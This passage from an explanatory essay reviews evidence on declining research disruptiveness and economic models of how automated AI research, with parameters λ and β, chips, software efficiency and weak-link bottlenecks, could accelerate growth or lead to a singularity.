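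Park and his co-authors replied in the same issue. In a preprint of the reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reran the analysis on their original data using the critics' statistical model, which adjusts separately for works without references. The average score still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010. They describe the fall for papers as roughly the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

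The comparison with Nobel papers is less impressive than it sounds, because the index barely separates them from ordinary papers. Comparing the new estimate with the old one is more informative. Before the correction, the preprint showed a fall of 0.16 by 1959 alone. With the correction, the fall over the whole 65 years is about half that. Missing references therefore seem to have created much of the measured decline in papers, as the critics argued, but some of the decline seems to remain, as Park and colleagues argued.

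They also found serious faults in the database the critics had used for papers. About a fifth of the entries they could check were not research, and the sample included *For Dummies* guides and 50 Dr. Seuss and Curious George books. The share of such material fell from 40% to 8% between 1945 and 2010, which could itself produce a falling trend. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in the database the original study had used, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there. The Economist reports that the critics then reconstructed the original data and got the same result, though Funk says the reconstruction was improper. Both sides used the same database for patents, so the complaint about non-research material doesn't apply to them.

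Removing papers without references may not be enough, because a paper that has lost only some of its references also scores too high. A later paper that cites the missing references can be wrongly counted as F instead of B. *In search of innovative potential* cites evidence that scores rise when a database covers less of the literature. If coverage is poorer for older work, part of the remaining decline could also be an error.

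The index also has a bias that would exist even in a perfect database. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that scores drift down as scientists publish more papers with longer reference lists. Later authors have many more chances to cite one of a paper's references if it has 50 than if it has five. According to The Economist, they found that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015. Wu and colleagues object that this period came after the steepest decline, and that the analysis left out papers with fewer than ten references, which may be the most disruptive.

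Park and colleagues had tried to remove this bias by randomly shuffling citations without changing how many references and citations each paper had. Holst and colleagues found that the average score fell almost as much in the shuffled data as in the real data. Park and colleagues answered that shuffling largely preserves the number of R papers, so the two averages are bound to move together. When they dropped R from the formula, scores fell in the real data and stayed flat in the shuffled data.

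The flat line may be automatic, which would make it weaker evidence than it looks. According to *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026), random shuffling leaves almost no B papers because it destroys the tendency of authors to cite related work together. Without B and R, the formula reduces to F ÷ F, which is 1 however long the reference lists become. The shuffled data therefore can't show whether longer lists caused the decline in the real data.

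Measures that don't use citations avoid these problems. Wu and colleagues compiled 105 studies of disruptiveness and report that the large majority found a decline. The exceptions include artificial intelligence research, where papers became more disruptive after 2014, and highly disruptive patents, which recovered after 2008. Three of the compilers are Park, Leahey and Funk, and most of the studies use some version of the same index on a few overlapping databases, so they provide far less independent evidence than 105 separate studies would. But the list also includes studies of patent texts, how often leading firms lose their position, and similarities between successive car models. Most of these cover a single industry or a short period.

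The disruption index for patents declines even after the critics' correction, but this is compatible with the rise in breakthroughs per dollar. The index averages over all patents, while the count of breakthroughs includes only the best. If firms file many more minor patents and the number of important ones grows slightly, the average will fall as the number of breakthroughs rises. That would also help explain why each patent is now associated with less growth.

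Something similar may have happened in science. In one study of 41 million papers, listed by Wu and colleagues, the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. Since there are now far more scientists, this would mean that each one produces fewer such papers. But if missing references inflated the scores of older papers most, the 1965 share is too high and the number of highly disruptive papers may have grown.

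## When automated research would outrun falling productivity

A country that keeps its growth steady by adding researchers will eventually run out of people to recruit, but machines that do research could remove that limit. They could raise growth for a few decades or make it accelerate, depending on λ, β and what determines the number of machines.

### Machines that only add researchers

Suppose a country's technology is growing by 1% a year, with λ at 1, β at 3 and a constant number of researchers. The country then adds nine machine researchers for every human one, and never adds any more. Growth jumps to 10% a year, but falls to 2.5% after ten years and is back to 1% after thirty. By then technology is 2.15 times as advanced as when the machines arrived, compared with 1.24 times if they had never been added.

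The increase could be much more than tenfold. The survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2025) starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about a thousand trillion computations a second. If AI software were as capable and efficient as a brain, the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million AI researchers, roughly the number of human researchers employed worldwide.

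Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, get an even larger number for OpenAI alone: about 20 million researchers, though they allow for a tenfold error in either direction. They divide the amount of text OpenAI's computers can generate in a day by the amount a model produces on a task that would take a researcher one working day. They assume that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

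The stock of Nvidia chips has been doubling about every ten months. If the number of machine researchers grew at that pace, research effort would rise by 83% a year, compounded continuously. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4 for the whole economy. With those values, technology would eventually grow by 26% a year. Growth could therefore be very fast despite steeply diminishing returns, as long as the number of machines kept rising. Trammell and Korinek point out that people would still have to build the chips, which limits how long this could last. But information-processing equipment takes up less than 2% of American GDP, so its production could grow a great deal before reaching that limit.

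### When better software supplies the researchers

Developers can also get more researchers out of the chips they already have. If a better program does the same work with half the computing, the same data centre can run twice as many copies of it. Writing C for the amount of hardware and A for the efficiency of the software,

S = C × A

Substituting this into the idea production function gives

growth of A = α × (C × A)^λ × A^(−β)

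If the amount of hardware is fixed, growth is therefore proportional to A^(λ−β). A 1% improvement in software adds 1% more researchers, which raises growth by λ percent. It also makes the next improvement harder to find, which lowers growth by β percent. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, stays steady if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller.

The next table shows how long each doubling of software efficiency takes when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

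| β | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 year | 0.57 years | 0.33 years | 0.19 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3.4 | 1 year | 5.3 years | 28 years | 147 years |

If β is 0.2, each doubling of software multiplies its growth rate by 1.74 (2 to the power of 0.8). The doublings get shorter so quickly that an infinite number would fit into 2.35 years. Economists call the date at which the solution to such an equation becomes infinite a singularity. If β is 3.4, software would take longer than a human lifetime to double four times.

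Bloom and colleagues estimated 0.2 for computer chips and, in 2017, 3.4 for the American economy. Neither estimate necessarily holds for AI software.

Trammell and Korinek suggest several reasons why machine researchers might also face weaker diminishing returns than human ones. A laboratory can spend a larger budget on one bigger, well-connected system, while people can only exchange ideas slowly through speech and writing. A large model might combine more ideas at once than a human mind can. Developers could also run many copies of their best system, so adding researchers need not lower their average ability.

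Research may need information that comes only from making and using products. If so, even millions of excellent machine researchers would eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to generate that information.

### Whether a singularity means infinity

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect that friction and physical limits would bend accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve well before the singularity. They say that nobody yet knows where the bend would come. If software efficiency had risen a millionfold by then, the equation would have been a useful guide up to that point, even though the infinite growth it eventually predicts is impossible.

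Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can also accelerate forever without reaching a singularity. In the equation above, when λ is larger than β, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. If each doubling instead added the same amount to the growth rate, each would still be shorter than the last, but infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. The usual equation excludes this case. A singularity also requires the time between generations of AI systems to shrink towards zero.

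Ord calls the process in these models an "efficiency explosion", because the machines become more numerous without becoming cleverer. That makes the models somewhat conservative, since developers could also make the machines cleverer. But we can learn little from them about how much more a cleverer machine would discover, which may matter more than the number of copies.

### Estimates for software

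Erdil and colleagues estimated λ/β for the American economy and for several kinds of software in the same study. Growth on fixed hardware can accelerate only if the ratio exceeds 1.

| Kind of software | Best estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.08 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
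| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.58 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.54 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Four of the five best estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers is entirely above 1. The chess estimate is the most precise and the only one below 1.

The precision differs because Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of Stockfish's progress and only one average rate for each of the others. In computer vision, the computing needed for a given result had halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and they compared this rate with the number of people who had published papers on the subject. Since one rate can't determine two exponents, they began with a wide range of plausible values, centred on a ratio of 1, and used the data to narrow it. The resulting estimates reflect the data but still depend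 partly on the starting range.

A more recent study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues cite, gives best estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Two of its three 90% ranges include 1, and the lowest starts at 0.38.

Chan and colleagues give reasons why such estimates could be wrong in either direction:

- AI developers were using rapidly growing amounts of computing while they improved their software. Some improvements, including the transformer design behind modern language models, help much more at large scale. The estimates may therefore credit researchers with gains that depended on more hardware, and overstate what they could achieve with a fixed amount.
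- Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. This would make λ/β too low.
- A count of authors may leave out people in neighbouring fields who contributed to the progress, or include people who did not. The effect on λ/β depends on whether their numbers grew faster or more slowly than the rest.
- The estimates measure the computing needed to train a model, while the number of machine researchers depends on the computing needed to run one. Nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates.

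The last problem is the most basic, because the feedback loop depends on the step from better software to more researchers. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models, describes a similar weakness in a different model that two of its researchers helped write. The most uncertain link in that model is how much algorithmic progress would speed up as AI becomes more capable. The two researchers call their calibration "very loose", but they find no overwhelming evidence against a long and rapid acceleration.

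A few years of faster progress would not settle the question either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, points out that improvement may last a few generations and then slow because of diminishing returns, limited computing power and the growing cost of checking new systems.

### How quickly software could accelerate

The ratio λ/β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how much each improvement raises the growth rate. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. They assume that AI software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the last, and progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

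A λ of 1.40 is hard to interpret, because duplicated work should push λ below 1. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio of λ to β stays the same, β falls to 0.72 and the tenfold acceleration takes 23 months. The doubtful value of λ therefore doesn't matter much on its own.

Smaller values of both exponents make a bigger difference. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, uses a λ/β of 1.25 for software. From a λ of 0.4 it derives a β of 0.32, with about tenfold uncertainty.

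| λ | β | Software improvement before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 370-fold | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 3,700-fold | 23 months |
| 0.40 | 0.32 | 3-trillion-fold | 6 years |

All three rows start with a doubling time of 4.5 months and assume full automation and enough computing power for experiments. In the last row, λ/β is only a little lower than in the others, but software would have to become trillions of times as efficient before progress was ten times as fast. It is hard to believe that λ and β would stay constant over such a range, or that so much improvement is possible. A ratio slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence for a dramatic acceleration, even though it satisfies the condition.

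How long acceleration takes also depends on the starting speed. Genewein and colleagues use threefold annual improvement as a cautious estimate of progress in algorithms, which is a doubling every 7.6 months. Starting from that speed, with the exponents in the first row, a tenfold acceleration would take 29 months instead of 17.

### Output that pays for more hardware

So far we have assumed a fixed amount of hardware. But if research makes the economy richer, firms can buy more machines, and those machines can do more research. This loop can operate even if AI software doesn't improve. From here on, A again means the level of technology in the whole economy.

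Suppose output depends on machines, K, and human workers, L, according to

Y = A × K^m × L^(1−m)

where m measures how much of production the machines do. In today's economy it is about one-third. If the number of workers is constant and firms invest a constant share of output, K eventually rises in proportion to Y. Then K is proportional to A × K^m, and solving for K gives

K is proportional to A^(1/(1−m))

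With m at one-third, a 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to 1.5% more machines. If machines do all the research, S is proportional to K, and

growth of A is proportional to A^(λ/(1−m) − β)

Growth accelerates if λ/(1−m) is larger than β, where m is the share of production done by machines. With λ at 1, β at 3 and m at one-third, λ/(1−m) is only 1.5, so automating research alone is not enough. Machines would also have to do more than two-thirds of production.

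Automated research would still help an economy that fell short of this condition. In a slightly simpler model with the same λ and β, Trammell and Korinek find that long-run growth would rise from one-third of the rate of population growth to one-half. If the population grew by 1% a year, growth would rise from 0.33% to 0.5% a year, a much smaller change than the burst of growth when the machines first arrived.

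### Why full automation can overcome a large β

When machines do all the work in production, including building more machines, m is 1 and output is A × K. Doubling the number of machines doubles output, so twice as many new machines can be built. The number of machines can therefore grow at a constant percentage rate even if technology doesn't improve.

Suppose firms invest enough for the number of machines to grow by 8% a year. If a constant share of the machines do research, research effort also grows by 8% a year. Let λ be 1, β be 3 and technology be growing by 2% a year. Advancing technology then lowers research productivity by 6% a year. Research effort grows faster than productivity falls, so the growth rate of technology rises by 2% of its level in the first year, from 2% to 2.04%.

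Better technology also lets each machine build more machines. After a year, the number of machines is growing by 8.16% a year instead of 8%, which keeps growth accelerating.

| Technology (start = 1) | Years elapsed | Growth of machines | Growth of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 25 | 16% | 4% |
| 4 | 37.5 | 32% | 8% |
| 8 | 43.75 | 64% | 16% |

In the model, growth reaches a singularity after 50 years. A larger β delays the singularity but doesn't prevent it. If β were 7, technology would initially grow at 1% a year instead of 2%, and the singularity would come after 100 years. The growth of machines that build machines tends to speed up as technology improves, unlike population growth.

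Land and minerals could slow this down, because machines can't make more of them. Trammell and Korinek report that payments for natural resources are less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5%, m could rise only to 0.95, and λ/(1−m) would be 20, far above any estimate of β for the economy or for the crops that Bloom and colleagues studied. If machines could not substitute for resources at all, resources would take a growing share of income and eventually hold growth back. Even then, Trammell and Korinek expect growth to accelerate for a substantial period first.

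The argument holds only if production is almost entirely automated. A robot factory that still depended on human electricians could not double its output just by doubling its robots.

### Aghion, Jones and Jones on partial automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out several of these possibilities in a 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, summarizes their analysis, which starts with a machine that improves itself at a rate that depends on its current capability. If each improvement makes the next harder, progress fades. If returns increase, the machine's capability reaches infinity in finite time. The condition λ > β expresses the same idea but shows the two opposing forces separately.

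They also studied economies in which machines do only part of the work. Their central idea, in Trammell and Korinek's account, is that automation lets people concentrate on whatever machines can't yet do. If half the tasks people still do are automated, the same workforce can devote twice as many people to each task that is left. When machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output can grow at a steady rate. Automation can therefore sustain growth without accelerating it, and much of past growth may have worked this way.

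In another version, machines are better substitutes for people, and growth can accelerate before either research or production is fully automated. Suppose machines take over the same share of workers' tasks in both. If λ is 1, β is 3 and machines already account for a third of production, growth accelerates once machines take over more than two-thirds of those tasks. At exactly two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology leads to 4.5% more machines, which raises research effort by 3%, just enough to offset a β of 3.

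Their appendix gives a reason why automating research might even slow growth. A firm pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until a rival produces something better. In their example, innovation takes two stages and AI speeds up only one of them. Inventions from the other stage become obsolete sooner, so firms invest less in making them, and growth falls. More machines would not restore the incentive to invest. But a government or a very large firm might pay for the research anyway, so this problem seems less certain to slow growth than a shortage of good ideas.

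### Several kinds of research that help each other

A single β for the whole economy hides large differences between fields. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into sectors, where discoveries in one help research in the others. Better chips, for example, let software researchers run more AI systems, which can then help design chips and medicines. These discoveries also raise economic output, which pays for more chips and more research.

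Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its rate keeps rising, if these loops together overcome diminishing returns. According to their column, whether this happens in the basic model depends only on workers' share of income, how quickly returns diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that machines do in each sector. If machines do the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once they take over 13% of workers' tasks.

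A simplified calculation shows how the threshold can be far below two-thirds. The size of the machine workforce depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software. Suppose machines do all the work that people do now, and the machine workforce grows by 1%. If λ/β is 5 for chips, 1.4 for software and one-third for other technology, this 1% eventually leads to the following further increases in the machine workforce.

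| Through | Further increase |
|---|---|
| Better chips | 5% |
| Better software | 1.4% |
| Higher output, which pays for more chips | 1.5% |
| Total | 7.9% |

If machines do only a fraction of the work in every sector, each increase shrinks in proportion. With 10% of tasks automated, the extra 1% leads to only 0.79% more, then to 0.62%, and the effect dies out. With 12.7% automated, it leads to another full 1%, and the effect no longer dies out. This threshold is close to the 13% that Davidson and colleagues report. With only the last channel, roughly the case of Aghion, Jones and Jones, the threshold would be two-thirds.

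Most of the difference comes from chips. The λ/β of 5 is the inverse of the 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for β, and as Trammell and Korinek point out, that estimate assumes that chip makers didn't benefit from progress in other industries. If the true ratio were 2.5, the threshold would rise to about 19%, and if it were 1, to about 26%. Both are still modest amounts of automation, but doubling the threshold would change a forecast substantially.

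Growth rises gradually with automation at first, then sharply. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would double the long-run growth rate, while automating 13% would make growth explosive. An economist who extrapolated from the effect of automating the first few percent of tasks could easily underestimate the effect of automating the next few.

### A singularity within six years

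The paper simulates an economy in which machines do all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. When the starting point is set to match recent trends in AI progress, simulated output reaches a singularity within six years.

In the simplified calculation above, each 1% added to the machine workforce returns 1.4% from fully automated software research and another 0.3% from 5% automation elsewhere. The total of 1.7% is well above the 1% needed for growth to accelerate. Software research would be enough by itself if its λ/β really is 1.4. If the ratio is closer to the 0.83 that Erdil and colleagues found for chess, software alone would fall short, but the 5% automation elsewhere would lift the total to about 1.15%, and growth would still accelerate, though more slowly. Below a ratio of about 0.7, growth would not accelerate.

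Davidson and colleagues describe the simulation as a rough illustration, and warn that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. The six-year result depends on several assumptions:

- Machines already do all software research when the simulation begins. The six years don't include the time developers need to get there.
- People and machines combine in such a way that plentiful machine work can always make up for scarce human work. This rules out weak links, the tasks that nothing else can replace. Davidson and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important, but find that growth can still explode if machines take over new tasks quickly enough.
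- λ and β keep their historical values as research effort rises far beyond anything in the historical data. Limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once would lower λ.
- Twice the computing or twice the software efficiency provides twice the research labour, and the research needs no other input that grows more slowly.
- Firms invest part of their higher output in chips, and manufacturers can build factories and power supplies quickly enough to deliver them.

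The first assumption affects when an explosion could start, and the others affect whether it could start. The estimate of λ/β for software matters most for the six-year case, since software research provides more than four-fifths of the return in the simplified calculation. For the 13% threshold, the estimate for chips matters much more than the one for software. The chip estimate rests on four decades in which human engineers designed every generation with a growing research budget.

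## What would still slow machine researchers

Economists have estimated λ and β from human research. Some of the reasons that research became less productive would not apply to machines. Others would apply just as much, and machines may have problems that people don't.

### Training and talent

Every human researcher has to learn her field from the beginning, but developers can copy a trained AI model. Benjamin Jones suggests in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that AI may escape the burden of knowledge he described in human inventors, because one system can draw on many fields at once.

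Removing the burden would help, but perhaps not by much. In the earlier example of his theory, the burden added 0.5 to β. Without it, a β of 3.1 for the whole economy would fall to 2.6. To keep growth constant after technology doubled, a country would then need about 6 times as much research instead of 8.6 times.

The millionth copy of a machine researcher is also as able as the first. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of β fell from about 1.7 to 0.9 once they allowed for the falling ability of human researchers. If they are right, the lower figure applies better to machines.

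### Used-up opportunities and slow experiments

In Kortum's model of research as random testing, it makes no difference whether people or machines run the tests. A laboratory that has tried 1,000 dyes and then has machines try another 999,000 can expect only about seven of the new dyes to be better than every dye tried before them.

Machines could do better than this by choosing what to test. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites work in which AI ranks candidate molecules and materials before anyone tests them. Better ranking raises the chance that each test succeeds, but that chance would start falling again from its higher level unless the predictions kept improving.

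Experiments on the physical world would also remain slow. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years even if a machine designed it. AI might help drug companies most by reducing the number of failures. About 12% of drugs entering human trials won approval in DiMasi and colleagues' data. If better predictions doubled that share, companies would need half as many trials for each approved drug, even if every trial cost as much and took as long as before.

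### Copies that think alike

Machine researchers could duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, that copies of one model share the same biases. He writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

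People who use the same AI tools may already have a mild form of this problem. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others that found the range of topics in the natural sciences narrowed by nearly 5% as researchers adopted AI.

More duplication means a lower λ, and even a fairly small drop could have a large effect. One reading of the estimates in Chan and colleagues puts β for AI software at 0.72. At that value, software progress on fixed hardware would accelerate if λ were 1 but not if it were 0.7.

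Still, machines have advantages in working together. Copies can share code and experimental results immediately, and a new copy can start work without being taught about the project. Trammell also thinks that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are much easier to modify than brains. So λ could be higher or lower for machines than for people, and estimates from human research don't show which.

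### Benjamin Jones's model of AI in research

If machines are excellent at some research tasks and useless at others, the tasks they can't do will hold up the work. In Benjamin Jones's model, the size of this slowdown depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how good they are at those tasks, and how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

Economists measure that last property by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, no amount of one task can fully replace another. When it is one-half, tasks combine like the stages of a journey, where the total time is the sum of the time each stage takes. (Jones uses a different but equivalent measure.)

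Suppose a project takes 100 days, and machines do the tasks that take up 33 of them. If the machines become infinitely fast, the project still takes 67 days. But the laboratory no longer spends anything on those tasks, so it can hire 50% more people and finish in about 44 days. Research therefore becomes at most 2.25 times as fast.

Jones chose one-third because labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. But the rest includes buildings, materials and instruments such as particle accelerators, which AI can't replace. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, infinite ability at them would speed up research by just 44%.

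The limit rises quickly once machines also take over tasks from people.

| Share of people's research tasks that machines take over | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

All of these figures assume infinitely capable machines, which makes the top rows look small and the bottom row look enormous. The share of tasks machines can do matters more than how well they do them. For research to go ten times as fast, even infinitely capable machines would have to take over about half of the tasks people do now. Machines that took over 80% would need to be only about ten times as productive as today's research machines.

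The table also assumes that σ is one-half. Jones takes this value from a study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how contributions combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found that σ was about one-half in the median field. The study compared teams of people, so its estimate may not hold when people work with machines.

His other evidence is that researchers have already had huge improvements in single tasks. He writes that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not advanced nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins, brought a similar improvement in one task but did not greatly speed up drug design as a whole.

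The limits should differ a lot between fields. Very capable AI could speed up pure mathematics and software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking. Experiments make up much more of the work in particle physics and drug development, so the speed-up there should be smaller. These are only the immediate effects, and they would fade if β is positive.

Even a small speed-up would matter if it lasted. Over 150 years, living standards rise about 15-fold at 1.8% annual growth and about 50-fold at 2.6%.

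### Research that has to happen in order

A laboratory that had automated every task would still have to do some of them in order, because engineers often need the result of one test before they know what to test next. With more staff they can run more tests at the same time, but they still have to wait for the first result before starting a test that depends on it.

The usual idea production function leaves this out. Even with a low λ, enough researchers could make technology advance as fast as anyone liked.

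Trammell instead proposes that a laboratory can make good use of only a limited number of researchers at any moment, and that any beyond this ceiling add nothing. Better tools raise the ceiling. For example, an accurate simulator lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and Anthropic has developed software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

The outcome then depends on how fast the ceiling rises. Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.72 and the amount of hardware is fixed, so each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of machine researchers. Suppose also that the laboratory is already at its ceiling.

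| Rise in the ceiling with each doubling of software efficiency | Effect on the growth rate of software |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | Rises 21% |
| 1.8-fold | Rises 9% |
| 1.65-fold | Stays the same |

In the top row, the ceiling keeps up with the number of researchers, so progress accelerates just as it would without one. In the middle row, progress accelerates more slowly. In the bottom row, automating research may raise the growth rate at first, but the rate then stops rising.

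We can't tell from past growth rates which row is right. Trammell thinks laboratories have usually been short of researchers rather than of ways to use them. If so, the ceiling had little effect on the data economists used to estimate λ, and their estimates could be correct for the past but far too optimistic about a millionfold increase in researchers.

He suggests measuring the ceiling directly. Experimenters could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and see how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. The test could also show how much that size increases with better coordination software.

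A ceiling on research would not necessarily stop rapid economic growth, because machines that build more machines could keep multiplying without new discoveries.

### Computing power for experiments

In AI research, many experiments consist of training models, which requires the same kind of chips that the machine researchers run on. A developer with a fixed number of chips therefore has to divide them between running the researchers and running their experiments.

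Suppose a developer devotes half its chips to thinking and half to experiments, and σ is again one-half. If better software makes thinking ten times as efficient, the developer can move some chips from thinking to experiments, but research goes only 2.3 times as fast. If thinking needed no chips, all of them could go to experiments, and research would go four times as fast. If thinking and experiments both became ten times as efficient, research would go ten times as fast.

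A lot depends on whether experiments get cheaper along with thinking. They should if better training methods let researchers run the same experiment with less computing, or if small experiments reliably predict results in large models. But if researchers have to test ideas at the size of the latest model, experiments may not get cheaper, because they will grow with the models. Chan and colleagues noted that some of the most important improvements in AI software help much more at large scale.

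Better judgement would also save computing power, since a researcher who makes good guesses needs fewer experiments for each discovery. Trammell expects that AI systems could improve their judgement much faster than people can. But the record of AI research so far can't show how much computing power matters, because the number of researchers and their computing power grew quickly at the same time.

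More chips wouldn't remove every delay either. They let a developer run more experiments at once, but each experiment includes calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, and only technical advances such as faster chips can shorten that wait. If every generation of models took three months to train and depended on the results of the last, a developer could train at most four generations a year, however many chips it bought.

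The six-year route to a singularity simulated by Davidson and colleagues leaves out this whole problem.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Faster research would still face similar obstacles in the rest of the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck" because slow tasks hold back discovery in each field, and the fields with slow discovery then hold back the economy.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Charles Jones and Tonetti, 2026) studies these economy-wide obstacles, which it calls weak links. In the paper's model, producing anything requires many tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3.

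Jones and Tonetti estimate that since 1950, machines in American private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Firms have therefore kept handing tasks to machines, and this has contributed more to TFP growth than machines getting better at the tasks they already did. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth since then would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

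They also asked what would happen if AI made software unlimited and free. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP. If σ is one-half, production is again like a job that takes 100 days, of which software takes two. With unlimited software the job takes 98 days, so the economy produces about 2% more (100 ÷ 98). If σ is 0.3, the gain is 0.9%.

Charles Jones (2026) draws a parallel with the history of computing in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive, because people still have to decide what to calculate.

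The gain remains surprisingly small even if AI does far more than write software. Jones and Tonetti suppose machines become infinitely productive at all the thinking people are now paid to do, which they put at one-third of GDP. Output then rises by less than a fifth. Jones's essay puts the gain at 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay.

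But this calculation changes nothing else in the economy, so the people who used to do the thinking produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved into the remaining jobs and were as productive as the people already there, output would rise by nearly half instead of 19%. Many would be worse electricians or nurses than the existing ones, at least at first, so the gain would probably fall between those two figures. The software example has the same weakness. With σ at one-half, moving software's workers and equipment to other uses would double the gain to about 4%.

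### Simulated growth paths

Jones and Tonetti also simulated an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, close to the estimates for the American economy. In one version, machines improve as fast as they have in private business as a whole. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
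|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income becomes infinite | Not for at least 75 years | Before 2060, if machines can take over every task |

In the slow version, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be if growth had stayed at 2% a year. Whether machines can eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people makes little difference for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task. If 3% still need people, it eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at their own work.

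In an intermediate case, the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and growth climbs extremely slowly towards 19% a year. Weak links in this model therefore delay fast growth much more than they limit it, unless some tasks can never be automated.

The fast version's growth rate for 2040 rose from nearly 10% in the March draft to 13% in Jones's slides from May 2026, while the slow version hardly changed. The fast version also assumes that growth has already risen to 4.2% at the start, about twice the historical U.S. average. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between.

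Both versions depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks firms had automated and when. Jones and Tonetti asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge, decade by decade, whether machines did them, an approach they call "heroic". By this count, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines could have improved as little as 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, and automation would explain much less of past growth.

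### How fast automation would have to be

Critics of the model mostly object to its pace of automation. Since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of people's remaining tasks each year. In the model, raising this rate by one percentage point adds about 1.4 percentage points to growth if machines' share of income stays constant. One point comes from people moving to the tasks that are left, and 0.4 from having fewer weak links.

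Weak links don't rule out very fast growth. For incomes to grow by 10% a year, machines would have to take over about 7% of people's remaining tasks every year, and for 30% growth, about 21%. Even in software and computer manufacturing, where automation has been fastest, the rate has been only a little over 4% a year.

Davidson and colleagues also found that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks, so the two teams disagree more about how soon this will happen than about how bottlenecks work.

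The blog Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Its author expects robots to match people at general physical work around the end of this decade, after which the remaining weak links would be things like energy supply rather than human labour. Much of the case rests on the rapid increase in the length of task that AI can complete in METR's tests. But those tests measure work on computers, and it is a guess that physical work will follow the same path. The blog's better point is that the data behind the simulations end between 2017 and 2023, so they contain almost nothing about recent AI.

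Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes several other objections:

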